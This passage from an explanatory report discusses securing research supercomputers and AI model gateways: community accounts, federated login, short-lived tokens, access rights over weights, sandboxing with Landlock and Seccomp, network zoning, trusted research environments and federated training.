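Privacy is the other objection. Job names and commands can reveal what a group is working on long before it publishes, and questions to a hosted model may contain unpublished ideas or patient details. ACCESS tells users that it may use logged information for administration, operations, accounting, monitoring and security, and may share it with cooperating organisations only for those purposes. These terms rule out passing the logs to a rival group, but "monitoring" is broad enough to allow nearly any surveillance by the centre.

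A centre can meet much of this objection by starting with data such as hours used and power readings, which reveal little about the content of someone's research. Staff could read users' commands or questions only after an alarm and with a second person's approval, and delete the rest after a fixed time. Filtering a hosted model's traffic is harder to reconcile with privacy, because software has to read every question to find the harmful ones.

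Since most alarms will be false, staff should also ask the head of the project before they stop a job or punish anyone. Stopping a job in error can set a group back by days. A message takes a minute, and the project head usually knows whether a student is supposed to be training a language model. A monthly list of each member's computing hours would let project heads spot borrowed accounts and side businesses that power profiles could not reveal, but it would not help if the project head were responsible for the misuse.

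## How can a gateway know who is asking and limit what they may do?

Staff need to know who submitted a suspicious job before they can ask that person about it, but a community account can make hundreds of users appear to the supercomputer as one. A centre can attach the user's name to each job and limit what the shared account can do. Newer systems go further by giving each user a short-lived credential that covers only the task at hand.

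### Repairing the community account

On TeraGrid, where community accounts began, the gateway used its own certificate to create a temporary one when a user logged in, and this temporary certificate carried the identifier attached to each job. According to Basney and colleagues, the gateway could also add the user's email address and the network address of their computer, in case a break-in had to be investigated. Supercomputers without the software to read these details ignored them, so each centre could upgrade when it was ready.

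One version of TeraGrid's job submission software let a centre block a single suspicious user by their identifier. The next version could only record the identifier, though by then the team had found less need for blocking. Many gateways submitted their jobs by SSH instead. After each submission, they could run a short script, *gateway-submit-attributes*, to send the job's number and the user's identifier to an audit database.

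XSEDE, TeraGrid's successor, later moved this reporting to a web service and had each gateway create a digital key to report the user behind every job. The scheduler still had no record of that user, so XSEDE combined the gateway's reports with the scheduler's records afterwards, according to *Improving Science Gateways usage reporting for XSEDE*. The combined records are good enough for counting users or investigating an incident, but they arrive too late to block a job that should not run.

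Hazlewood and Woitaszek looked at the problem more broadly in 2011. They surveyed TeraGrid's gateways and described a pilot with one of them, GridAMP, which changed how it connected to the Kraken supercomputer. Basney and Welch list their recommendations:

- account for each user's consumption separately
- limit what the community account can do on the supercomputer, for example with a restricted shell
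- keep each user's data apart from shared software and data
- give the gateway's developers individual accounts
- use short-lived certificates for remote access.

A shell is the program that takes typed commands and starts other programs. A restricted shell starts only the programs on a list. If the list holds only the three programs a gateway needs, an intruder who takes over the gateway can run only those three. TeraGrid had a "community shell" that also controlled access to data, according to *TeraGrid Science Gateways*. Brandt, Dooley and Richard (2022), in a paper also called *Securing Science Gateways*, presented early work on pieshell, a restricted shell that runs as an ordinary program and needs no changes to the operating system.

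Restricted shells suit gateways that run only a few fixed programs. They offer little protection for a notebook service, because anyone who can run Python can use it to open files and start other programs.

Individual accounts for developers can also protect the gateway's software from tampering. If developers install software from the community account, any job under that account may be able to replace it, so an intruder could change what other users run. If only the developers' accounts can change the software, the community account just needs permission to run it.

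XSEDE kept the shared account and tried to make it safer. In guidance that Indiana University archived in 2018, it told gateways to use community accounts instead of individual ones and to check programs, scripts and users' input. It also advised against SSH keys without passwords. Today's network, ACCESS, lets a gateway charge its heaviest users' jobs to allocations that those users obtain themselves. ACCESS's *Science Gateways for Developers and Operators* notes that the jobs still run under the community account, so the operating system, which controls access to files, cannot distinguish these users from the gateway's other users.

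The only complete fix is to give every user a separate account on the supercomputer. Much of enrollment has become automatic since TeraGrid's time, because a gateway can now rely on users' universities to identify them.

### Logging in through a university

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation determines what they may do. With federated login, the university handles authentication, while the gateway and the project handle authorisation. For example, a university can confirm that Maria is one of its doctoral students, but it cannot decide whether she may use a hospital's model.

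The gateway rarely deals with each university directly. It uses a go-between such as CILogon or Globus Auth, which many universities and gateways already trust. A typical login goes like this:

1. Maria opens the gateway, which sends her browser to the go-between.
2. She picks her university from a list, and the go-between sends her to its login page. She enters her password there, plus a second proof if the university asks for one. The gateway never receives the password.
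3. The university sends the go-between a signed statement that she has logged in, usually with her name, email address and institution.
4. The go-between issues an access token, which the gateway receives.
5. The gateway checks the token and looks up what Maria may do. This is the authorisation step.
6. The gateway submits her job to the supercomputer, either under her own account or under the community account.

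A gateway that doesn't authorize users separately after they log in admits anyone with a university login. Apache's *Account Creation & Login*, a guide for gateways built with the Airavata software, describes one way to add this step. People can log in through CILogon with their university credentials, but someone then has to add them to a group, such as ordinary users or administrators with read-only access.

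Basney and Welch advise gateways to avoid managing passwords, since a gateway that stores none cannot leak any. The gateway then depends on the university, and a thief with Maria's university password can enter every gateway that accepts the university's logins, unless a second proof of identity is required. Federated login also doesn't protect the centre's login nodes if they still accept permanent SSH keys, because a thief with one of those keys can log in directly.

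### What a token contains and what a thief gains from it

The token that Maria's programs send with each request might contain the following:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | User 20417 | Links the request to a person |
| Audience | The model service at one centre | Stops other services from accepting the token |
| Permitted actions | Ask questions | Rules out everything else, such as downloading weights |
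| Expiry | 17:00 today | Limits how long a stolen copy works |

The issuer signs all the fields in this kind of token together, so a thief who changes the expiry time makes the signature invalid. Without the audience field, a hacked service could take the tokens that Maria and its other users send and log in as them elsewhere.

Services can verify a signed token by themselves, which is fast, but they may accept a token that the issuer has cancelled. Other services check every token with the issuer, so they detect cancellations immediately, but each request takes longer.

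Most tokens work for whoever presents them, so the limits written into a token largely determine how much damage a thief can do with it. SSH certificates fall between tokens and permanent keys. The user still has a private key, but a central authority signs the matching public key together with the user's name and an expiry time. Login nodes trust the authority's signature, so they don't need to store every user's public key.

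| Stolen item | What the thief can do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent SSH key without a passphrase | Anything the owner can do, on every machine that accepts the key | Until someone removes the public half from each machine |
| Private key with a 12-hour certificate | Anything the owner can do, on machines that trust the authority | 12 hours at most |
| One-hour token for asking one model questions | Ask that model questions in the owner's name | One hour at most |

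A thief who copies the certificate at a random point in its lifetime has six hours on average to use it. If the 430 private keys that intruders gathered at Fugaku had worked only with such certificates, all of them would have stopped working before RIKEN told its partner institutions about the break-in.

Short token lifetimes are much less useful against an intruder who stays. Someone who controls a login node can copy each new token from a user's home directory. Many systems also issue a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. A stolen refresh token can be nearly as useful to a thief as a permanent key. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the theft in August 2025 of access and refresh tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to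 their customer records at Salesforce. The thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of data, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services.

Long training runs often don't need long-lived credentials. A running job relies on the user's account number, so it needs a credential only to contact another service, such as a backup server at another site. A token for that purpose can allow the job to add checkpoints but not to read or delete old ones, so a thief would gain little from stealing it.

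### FIRST: questions to a model on a supercomputer

Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago has built a gateway that combines many of these ideas. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes how the gateway lets researchers query language models that run on Sophia, a 24-node machine. In about ten months, the gateway served 76 users and answered 8.7 million requests.

A user logs in through Globus Auth with her institution's account and receives a token that lasts 48 hours. Her program sends the token with each request to the gateway, which runs on a virtual machine separate from the supercomputer. The gateway checks the token and applies the laboratory's rules about who may use the service. It also checks her Globus groups, because some models may be open only to people on a particular project. It records each request and limits how many she can send.

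The gateway then sends the question to Sophia through Globus Compute, a service that starts programs on remote machines. For this step, the gateway uses its own credential, which administrators keep hidden from users. Sophia's side of the service runs only functions that administrators have registered in advance. Someone who steals a user's token can therefore ask questions but cannot start a cryptocurrency miner or copy the weights.

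This is a new form of community account, since the gateway contacts the supercomputer under a single identity and keeps the record of who asked what in its own log. It is much safer than the old form because that identity can do very little. The hidden credential is still the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief could use it to bypass the gateway's checks on users and models.

The 48-hour lifetime is generous. In one speed test, a 70-billion-parameter model on a single node produced 1,677 tokens a second (tokens here being pieces of text). A thief who had that node to himself for the whole period could extract

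48 × 3,600 × 1,677 = 290 million tokens,

or about 3% of everything FIRST produced in ten months. Only the limit on requests prevents this. Cutting the lifetime to an hour would help as well, although a program that refreshes its tokens automatically would leave the refresh token for a thief to find.

Tanikanti and colleagues tested FIRST's speed but not its security. At one request a second, the gateway's extra steps raised the median response time to 9.2 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds for a direct connection to the model. Under heavy load, the gateway was faster than a direct connection because it queued requests better. One of the changes behind this speed has a security drawback. The gateway originally checked the user's token with Globus and opened a new connection for every request. Storing the results for frequent users saved two seconds per request, but a token that Globus has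 cancelled may now keep working until the stored result expires.

Privacy is another weak point of FIRST, which the paper presents as a private alternative to commercial clouds. The models run on the laboratory's own machine, but questions and answers pass through Globus Compute, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Before sending patient data this way, a hospital would have to find out what Globus can read and how long it keeps that information.

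### Isambard-AI: limits for users and administrators

Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs, was designed to require role-based access rights, multi-factor authentication and time-limited tokens across all its systems (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). Its designers chose these controls because they expected attention from state-sponsored hackers and corporate spies, and because they expected many users to come from commercial clouds and to prefer notebooks and web pages to a command line.

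Users enter through a web portal called Waldur. It sends them to their own university's login page through MyAccessID, a European intermediary, and receives their name, institution and email address. On a first visit, the portal creates an account and asks the user to accept the terms. People who prefer SSH go through a similar check and receive a signed certificate, so the login nodes don't need permanent keys, which often let users bypass federated login.

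Some users may not have to give a second proof of identity. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues write that users confirm their login with their university's authenticator app "where needed", which suggests that each university decides whether to require it. A centre that wants a second proof from everyone must either turn away universities that don't require one or run its own check.

The design is strictest for administrators. They manage the machine by sending it requests, and each request needs a token that authorises that particular function. The narrowest permission covers one kind of request to one address with fixed parameters. A program could have a token that lets it read the state of the nodes but not restart them. A public status page like the one at Fugaku needs only this read access. Administrators of the whole machine and administrators of one group's share of it have separate roles.

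The paper dates from April 2024, when only the first 168 GPUs were in place, so it describes a plan rather than experience. Narrow permissions also take work to maintain, because someone has to decide what each program needs and update the list when the program changes. An administrator in a hurry may grant every permission instead.

### Who needs which right over a model

Most users only need permission to ask a model questions. The table below is a reasonable starting point for a research group's unpublished model. The custodians are the one or two people who look after the finished version.

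| Right | Gateway user | Project member | Custodian | Main harm if someone misuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmful requests; copying the model through its answers |
| Fine-tune a copy | No | Yes | Yes | A version without the original's safeguards |
| Read weights | No | If the work requires it | Yes | Theft |
| Overwrite weights | No | No | With a second person's approval | An altered model reaches every user |
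| Delete | No | No | With a second person's approval | Loss of the model |

Ordinary file permissions cannot enforce all of this. Linux can stop a project member from overwriting a file, but it has no permission that lets her query a model without reading it. If she runs a fine-tuning job under her own account, she can copy anything the job can read. To let her fine-tune a model without being able to copy it, the gateway has to run the job under another account and return only the result. The fine-tuned version also has to stay on the gateway, because its weights would reveal most of what is in the original. The centre's administrators can usually do all five things regardless of what the table allows.

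Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert rate similar rights in their Access-Risk Matrix, which they developed for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all. In the matrix, "high" means that an attack would be much harder without this type of access, "medium" that the access helps considerably, and "low" that it helps only a little or indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

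| Type of access | Theft | Manipulation | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

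Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model is the riskiest kind of access to allow and that querying it is among the least risky. They put fine-tuning in the same category as direct changes to the weights. Research groups have good reason to treat the two separately, because if the gateway always saves a fine-tuned model under a new name, a mistake or a malicious change affects only the people who choose that version.

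It is hard to understand why read access that outlasts permission is marked "not applicable." A former student who can still open the project's directory can copy every new version of the model, which seems at least as serious as being able to ask the model questions.

The matrix covers outside experts who test unreleased or closed models for AI companies, usually under contract. Google supported the work, and the ratings are indicative judgements rather than measurements. A university has more users and vets them less carefully, so its risks may be higher across the matrix, but the rights probably still rank in the same order of risk. The biggest gap for a university is that the matrix has no category for a model being deleted or lost. This is perhaps because a large company keeps many copies, but four groups at Kyoto University had no usable backup when they needed one.

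### What researchers and administrators actually do

All these controls assume that someone keeps the list of users and their rights up to date. *It's almost like Frankenstein* (Nath, Soneji and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this happens by interviewing 14 researchers and 10 system administrators from 11 universities and one national laboratory. The interviews took place between August 2023 and June 2024 and lasted 52 minutes on average. Two of the team sorted the answers into themes and checked on a sample that they agreed. The study appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

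Twelve of the 14 researchers said that trust and mutual understanding, rather than formal rules, determined who could use what in their teams. One, who had begun with limited permissions on every folder and later opened them all to everyone, described the decisions as "completely arbitrary". Another shared a single account with four colleagues, which ACCESS forbids its users to do. This arrangement is like a small community account, but without a gateway to record who did what. The researcher's complaint, however, was that the five had to compete for computing time.

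Folders were often open to too many people. One team wanted to share some data with a temporary outside collaborator and, on the administrators' advice, copied it into a separate directory. The team then discovered that the collaborator could also open all its other directories, and it had not found a solution by the time of the interview. The researcher interviewed needed one folder from each simulation but had access to 63 others, and worried about deleting everything by mistake. Another researcher could open a professor's folder and, through it, other people's folders.

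Some people also kept their access after the work it was for had ended. Teams usually removed someone only when that person graduated or no longer needed access, and sometimes the project head forgot. Some former members could keep using the machines until their university closed their email account. An administrator said that people easily remember to add a colleague but hardly ever remember to remove one. Federated login helps because people who leave the university can no longer log in through it, but it doesn't block a student who moves to a rival group within the university.

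The official procedure for changing access is often so slow that people work around it. At many centres, the head of a project decides who may have access but has to ask an administrator to make the change. One researcher reported that staff sometimes did not reply for weeks. Another team, afraid that someone would delete its data, backed it up to Amazon's cloud and shared it from there. The backup was a sensible protection against loss, but it put a second copy outside the centre's control. Others bought their own servers or went back to their own computers, which the centre does not monitor.

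Administrators also use workarounds. The scheduler, login system and file system each set permissions in their own way, and one administrator called the result "hacks on top of hacks". Another compared it to Frankenstein, which gave the paper its title. Some rules existed only in code or in the memory of long-serving staff. Administrators hesitated to let professors set permissions themselves, because many professors rarely use the machines and could easily make a mistake.

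Twenty-four interviews can show that these things happen but not how often. The participants volunteered, received $100 each and described their own behaviour, and all but one of the administrators worked in the United States. People may also be reluctant to admit to breaking rules, so the study is more likely to understate bad habits than to overstate them. Only five of the 14 researchers expressed an overall negative view of their centres.

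Nath and colleagues recommend that centres formally define who owns each resource, let owners delegate access decisions within limits, remove rights automatically when a role or project ends, and manage permissions for all their systems in one place. They did not test any of these recommendations. Managing all permissions in one place would be the hardest, since every centre has a different mix of software. Three of the administrators already had portals where project heads could manage some access themselves, and the open-source program ColdFront lets project heads request resources and periodically review their members.

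Automatic removal would probably bring the quickest improvement. Suppose a group has 20 members who each stay for two years, so that ten leave every year. If the head reviews the list once a year, each of them keeps access for six months too long on average. At any moment the group then has

10 × 0.5 = 5 former members with working accounts,

or one account in five. Reviewing the list every three months would reduce this to between one and two. If every account has an end date from the start, the number falls close to zero, because forgetting to act now removes access instead of leaving it in place. The danger is that an account expires in the middle of someone's work. A reminder a month ahead and a renewal that takes the project head one click would prevent most of that, and jobs already in the queue could be allowed to finish.

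## How can users' programs be confined, and when should data and weights stay inside?

Even if every account belongs to a current member of the right project, a centre still runs files it knows nothing about. A gateway user uploads a script, a model or a list of settings, and a program on the supercomputer opens it. She may have downloaded the file from a stranger, or a thief may be using her token. In both cases the login check has succeeded, so the centre has to limit what the program can do while it runs.

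A settings file can be as dangerous as a program. Many scientific codes are written in C, C++ or Fortran, where a badly written program can accept more input than it has reserved memory for. A crafted file can exploit this to take over the program. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (Brandt, Morris and colleagues, 2025) points out that scientists write these codes to get results, and that few projects would pay for a full security audit. A gateway can check a short web form for strange values, but it can't easily check a large input file, such as the sea-floor map that a coastal simulation reads.

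Brandt and colleagues knew of no prominent public case in which attackers got in mainly through a science gateway. The September 2026 break-in through MONAI Label, in which AI agents abused a file upload, comes close.

### Barriers around a running program

The simplest barrier is to hide users from each other. By default, they can often see each other's commands, and their programs write temporary files to the same directory. A centre can give each user a private list of processes and a private temporary directory. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also separates users' files, network traffic and use of GPUs, so each user seems to have their own supercomputer, according to a talk by Andrew Prout summarised in *3rd High-Performance Computing Security Workshop* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2023). These barriers usually separate one account from another, so a gateway whose users share a community account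 needs a separate barrier for each job.

A container is a bundle that holds a program and the software it depends on. The centre can limit what a container has access to, for example by making only one project's directory visible and blocking the network. All containers on a node share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. Containers can also hide outdated or malicious software, and Guo and colleagues warn in their 2024 guide for NIST that some auditing tools cannot inspect their contents. The protection a container gives depends on its settings, and one that a user starts with the whole file system visible confines very little.

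Limiting system calls gives finer control. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. Seccomp, a Linux feature that Chrome and Firefox also use, lets a program block chosen kinds of system call. It can block all attempts to open files, but it cannot block only those for sensitive files, such as a list of passwords. Landlock, a newer feature, can restrict a program to particular directories.

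Data can also remain in a node's memory or GPUs after a job ends. If the next job can read that memory, it may expose part of someone's model. Guo and colleagues recommend resetting GPUs between jobs, checking that critical files have not changed, and rebooting nodes. If a ten-minute reboot follows every job, a node running one-hour jobs loses 14% of its time, while one running day-long jobs loses less than 1%. A centre with many short jobs could reset the GPUs after every job and reboot only after sensitive projects.

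Finally, the centre can block outgoing connections from compute nodes by default, since a training job whose data is already on the parallel file system rarely needs the internet. It can then allow a short list of destinations, such as a software registry, through a proxy that records each request. Name lookups, which turn a web address into a number, need the same controls because intruders have hidden stolen data in them and could use unrestricted lookups to get around the ban.

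### Giving up the network before reading the file

Such a ban is difficult for large simulations, which run as many processes across many nodes. The processes have to connect to each other at the start, usually through a system called MPI, so the job fails if the centre blocks the network at launch. If the centre leaves the network open, a program compromised by a malicious file can send data out or attack other machines.

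Brandt and colleagues' solution is to let the program lock itself in at the right moment:

1. The scheduler starts the processes, and they connect to each other through MPI.
2. Each process gives up the right to make new connections and to open files outside a few listed directories. It cannot take these rights back.
3. The program reads the user's file.
4. If the file takes over the program, the attacker is bound by the same restrictions, and so is any other program the attacker starts.

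The gateway must not let users choose the options on the program's command line, because the program reads those before step 2.

Landlock has been part of Linux since 2021, but it gained control over network connections later. Ordinary programs can use it without an administrator's help. SELinux and AppArmor, two older Linux systems, can express similar rules and are more mature, but administrators have to write and install the rules, and a program cannot switch them on halfway through a run.

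The team tried the method on three astrophysics codes:

| Code | What it calculates | Work needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein Toolkit | Neutron stars and black holes | One added line, by the team's account | Ran normally, and could not read or write in forbidden directories |
| Octo-Tiger | White dwarfs and other stars | A few dozen lines to lock every process and thread | Ran in about 92 seconds with or without Landlock |
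| FUKA | Starting data for pairs of neutron stars | A complete new gateway | A working service that needs no login |

The work took more effort than the small number of added lines suggests. Octo-Tiger also needed repairs before it would compile with the newer system's software. On one version of Linux, Landlock blocked the shared memory that a common variety of MPI uses, though the same test succeeded on another version. Brandt works on the Einstein Toolkit and Diehl co-wrote the paper that introduced Octo-Tiger. Someone new to a code would need longer to find the point after it finishes connecting and before it reads anything.

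Other members of the team then tried to break out. They attempted to list forbidden folders, to gain administrator rights in several ways, and to open a new command line from inside a text editor. The command line opened, but the restrictions still applied to it, and every attempt to become administrator failed. They could find out whether a forbidden folder existed by guessing its name. This is a small leak, though it might reveal a secret partner if a folder were named after them.

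More serious gaps remain. Landlock does not control UDP, the type of network traffic that name lookups use, so the team blocks it with Seccomp. A kernel flaw can defeat both tools. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, two sets of such flaws made public in 2026, let attackers alter files they should only be able to read, and only an updated kernel prevents that. A hijacked program can also start so many processes that the node stops working, unless the centre sets a limit by other means. It can also destroy earlier results in any directory where it may write. Giving each job a new directory prevents this.

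The people who built the defence also tested it, mostly with obvious attacks, so an independent test would be better evidence. Centres with very fast internal networks have another reason to run their own tests. Guo and colleagues warn that traffic on such networks may bypass the kernel and therefore SELinux's protection. Landlock also works through the kernel, so it may have the same weakness.

The study's FUKA gateway uses two programs. The first faces the internet and can do little more than read a handful of system files, receive web requests and pass them to the second. The second sends jobs to the Slurm scheduler. The team could not confine this second program in the time available, because Slurm needs so many permissions and would inherit any restrictions. The program with the connection most useful to an intruder therefore runs outside the sandbox, although it accepts requests only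 from its own machine.

Anyone can list all jobs on this gateway and download the results. That suits openly shared astrophysics, but access to an unpublished model would need to require a login. The demonstration is also small, since the machine that runs the gateway has 60 GB of memory and FUKA can need 300 GB for one problem.

None of the three codes trains AI models, but a gateway that offers a fixed training program could use the same order of steps. The program would connect its GPUs, give up its rights and only then open the user's dataset or pickle file. Some AI software opens more connections later in a run, so developers would first have to find out when theirs has finished opening them. A notebook cannot work this way because its user runs their own code from the start, so the centre has to limit the notebook from outside, with a container.

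### Where a public status page belongs

If confinement fails, the harm depends partly on what else the intruder can reach. The guide by Guo and colleagues recommends barriers between a supercomputer's access, computing, storage and management zones. Administrators should enter the management zone through extra checks, such as a single guarded machine or a private connection with its own login, and that zone's networks should not extend beyond the supercomputer. The guide strongly recommends separate physical networks for management, for fast traffic between nodes and for users. On some machines, an intruder with administrator rights on one compute node effectively has those rights on every node, so a barrier between zones may be the only remaining protection.

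A public status page, like the one through which intruders entered Fugaku, belongs in the access zone, which faces the internet. It needs only a few figures, such as how many nodes are busy and how many jobs are waiting. A safe design would work like this:

1. A program in the management zone collects the figures once a minute and writes them to a small file.
2. That program opens a connection to the web server and delivers the file.
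3. A firewall rejects any connection that the web server tries to open in the other direction.
4. The web server holds no password or key for any internal system.

An intruder who takes over the page can then publish false figures but has no ready-made path further into the system. The drawback is that visitors may see figures that are a minute old.

A science gateway can't be cut off this completely, because it has to submit jobs and collect results. The centre can let it reach only the scheduler's submission service and its own users' directories in the management and storage zones. NIST (2026) has since adapted 60 of its general security controls to supercomputers, which gives centres more detail to work from.

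Zones do little to stop downloads by project members, or by thieves with their credentials. Many centres place their data transfer nodes outside the usual firewall because firewalls slow large transfers.

### Bringing the researcher to the data

A trusted research environment is a closed computing environment where approved people can analyse sensitive data but not download it, and where someone checks the outputs before they leave. OpenSAFELY in England and the SAIL Databank in Wales use this arrangement for health records. Many such services follow the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs.

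For a doctoral student who wants to study hospital admissions, the process might go as follows:

1. She takes a course on confidentiality. She and her university sign an agreement that limits her to the approved project.
2. The service prepares only the variables she needs and replaces patients' names with codes.
3. She logs in with a second proof of identity to a virtual machine that has no open internet access. She can bring in her own code, but only approved software packages.
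4. She asks the service to release a result. A checker looks for anything that could identify a patient and then sends the result out or refuses.

Nothing prevents her from photographing the screen, so the service still has to choose its users carefully.

Checking works well for ordinary statistics. A person can read a table of averages in a few minutes and reject any figure based on fewer than, say, ten patients. A trained model is much harder to check, because nobody can read its weights and see whether they contain a patient's record. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, the records of 100,000 patients would fit into 5 GB. A model might memorise some records by accident, and a dishonest user could hide records in the weights.

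Staff at HIC, a Scottish service that provides health data for research, use an AI model to attack the researcher's model and score the risk that someone could recreate the original data. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* calls this a "white box attack", which means that staff have full access to the model's weights as well as its answers. HIC runs several types of attack and bases its decision on the worst case. It also asks for the model's accuracy and file size. A file much larger than the model needs would be a reason to look for something else inside.

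HIC also checks models on the way in. It asks for a licence and for evidence that the developers trained the model only on data that HIC may host, and it scans the files for malware. If researchers move a model between two projects inside the environment, it has to pass the exit checks for one and the entry checks for the other. HIC warns that the process involves several teams and is likely to take longer than usual, and it reserves the right to refuse.

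Testing with full access is the right standard, because anyone who downloads a released model will have full access. But a pass shows only that the attacks HIC tried did not work. Better methods of membership inference or data extraction may appear later, and HIC cannot recall a model after releasing it. HIC's guidance also sets no pass mark, so a team may spend months on a model without knowing whether HIC will release it.

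When a model fails, the service can keep the weights inside and let outsiders send the model questions, as with other hosted models. The service can still withdraw the model later, but someone has to pay for the GPUs that run it.

### Weights that should not leave at all

Some data is dangerous because of what a model can learn from it, even if it contains nothing private. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for new data about viruses, based on how much the data might help an AI system design a more harmful virus.

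| Level | Data, in outline | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread between species or escape detection | Only people with verified credentials |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more contagious, harmful or resistant to treatment | Approval of each use, inside a trusted research environment |
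| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than the known forms | Advance screening and the strictest closed environment |

The case for controlling data rests on experiments with Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of the training data, and the model did poorly on human viruses. Some of the people behind the proposal later trained it further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting sequences it had not seen. Leaving data out therefore offers little protection if anyone can download the data and use it to restore the ability.

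Exporting a model's weights also exports much of what the model has learned. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want environments to bar the export of raw weights from models trained on high-hazard data. They would allow other models to be exported after safety tests, with conditions on their use. The output checks would also screen for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions, which a privacy check would miss.

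Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses that need testing. The levels rest on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone, yet some models already predict how well viruses survive and spread from sequences. The rules would cover only new data, so existing public data would stay public. Existing trusted research environments have worked for health statistics but have not been shown to work for large AI training runs, which would need many GPUs inside the secure environment.

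Closed data also slows useful work. American committees that control access to genetic data can take months to decide, and researchers have complained of arbitrary refusals. The proposal includes guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and an exemption for viruses causing a serious outbreak. It would have Congress pay for a shared platform because small laboratories could not afford their own. It does less for reproducibility, because if the weights can never leave, other scientists can check a published result only by gaining admission themselves.

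### Moving the model and leaving the data

Sometimes several institutions want to train one model, but the law or their own rules forbid them to put their data in one place. Federated training sends the model to the data:

1. A central server sends the current weights to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own data for a while.
3. Each site returns its new weights, or the changes, to the server.
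4. The server averages them and starts the next round.

In the standard method, a site with more data counts for more. If site *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* records and returns the weights *w*ₖ, the new weights are

*w* = (*n*₁/*n*) *w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) *w*₂ + … 

For three sites with equal amounts of data that return 0.30, 0.36 and 0.45 for a particular weight, the new value is 0.37.

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes two large trials at US national laboratories. In one, four supercomputers with more than 1,700 GPUs from three manufacturers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on chemistry questions, with different kinds of questions at each site. Over eight rounds, the model's error on test questions (its "loss") fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it did better than a model trained at any single site.

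That shows the method works across very different machines. However, the federated model had an advantage over the single-site models, because each of them had seen only part of the subject. Comparing it with a model trained on all the data together would show how much accuracy federation loses. The chemistry questions were also public, so no secret data was at risk.

The other trial connected three nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos. They trained models with up to 70 billion parameters on recent research papers. Training speed for an 8-billion-parameter model rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 32. The laboratories have since used the system on classified machines with proprietary data.

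Queueing was a major problem. The four-site trial reserved nodes at every centre at the same time, but a smaller study had no reservations, so its jobs waited in each centre's normal queue. These delays were unpredictable and could last longer than the training. A method called FedQueue takes them into account. In a simulation that used recorded waiting times, it reached a target accuracy 60% faster than competing methods.

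Memory was the first bottleneck in these federated training trials. Kotevska and colleagues put one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at about 130 GB in 32-bit precision, but that figure fits 16-bit numbers, and 32-bit numbers would take 280 GB. Even at 16 bits, a server that holds three sites' copies and their average needs 560 GB, and the teams ran this work on shared login nodes. They reduced the load by compressing the weights and sending them in pieces. Intruders collected keys from login nodes in 2020, so a centre that runs federated training there should protect the weights as they pass through.

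Raw data stays at home, but the updates can reveal some of it. Take a very small model that predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure:

risk = *a* × age + *b* × pressure + *c*.

In the usual training method, a patient's record changes *a*, *b* and *c* in proportion to her age, her blood pressure and 1, respectively. If she is 50 and her blood pressure is 140, the changes are in the ratio 50 : 140 : 1. Anyone who receives an update based on her record alone can read both values from it. Recovering values from a real update is far harder because it mixes many records and steps, but researchers have rebuilt training examples from the updates of much larger models. Membership inference can work on updates too.

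Sites can encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the total. They can also use differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record and adds random noise. Stronger privacy requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. According to Kotevska and colleagues, researchers have shown improved versions only in controlled tests, and nobody has validated a way to measure the remaining leakage from a system of this size.

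Each site also has to run someone else's software on its most sensitive data. Kotevska and colleagues favour signed programs, with each site deciding which reviewers' signatures to trust. A site can add the containers and system call limits described above, so that a bad program can send back only weights.

### What to keep inside, and at what price

| Measure | Speed | Convenience | Reproducibility |
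|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding users from each other | Little effect | Colleagues cannot look at each other's jobs to help with a fault | No effect |
| Containers | Programs built for the machine often run faster | Someone has to keep the software in each container up to date | Better, because the software travels with the program |
| Landlock and Seccomp | No slowdown in the one code timed | Developers must list every file and connection the program needs | The same list may fail on another system |
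| Clearing nodes | Seconds or minutes between jobs | Users hardly notice | Better, because each job starts from a clean state |
| Egress control | A proxy can slow downloads | Users have to request blocked sites | Programs that download software as they run will fail |
| Trusted research environment | Days or months for approvals and checks | No personal tools or quick downloads | Others need approval before they can repeat the work |
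| Federated training | Each round may wait for the slowest site | Contracts and compatible software at every site | Hard, because no one can see all the data |

Every centre has the resources to hide users from each other, reset GPUs and keep its web pages away from the management network. The closed arrangements are too burdensome to be the default. A group that plans to publish its data and weights, as the Apertus team did, would gain very little from them.

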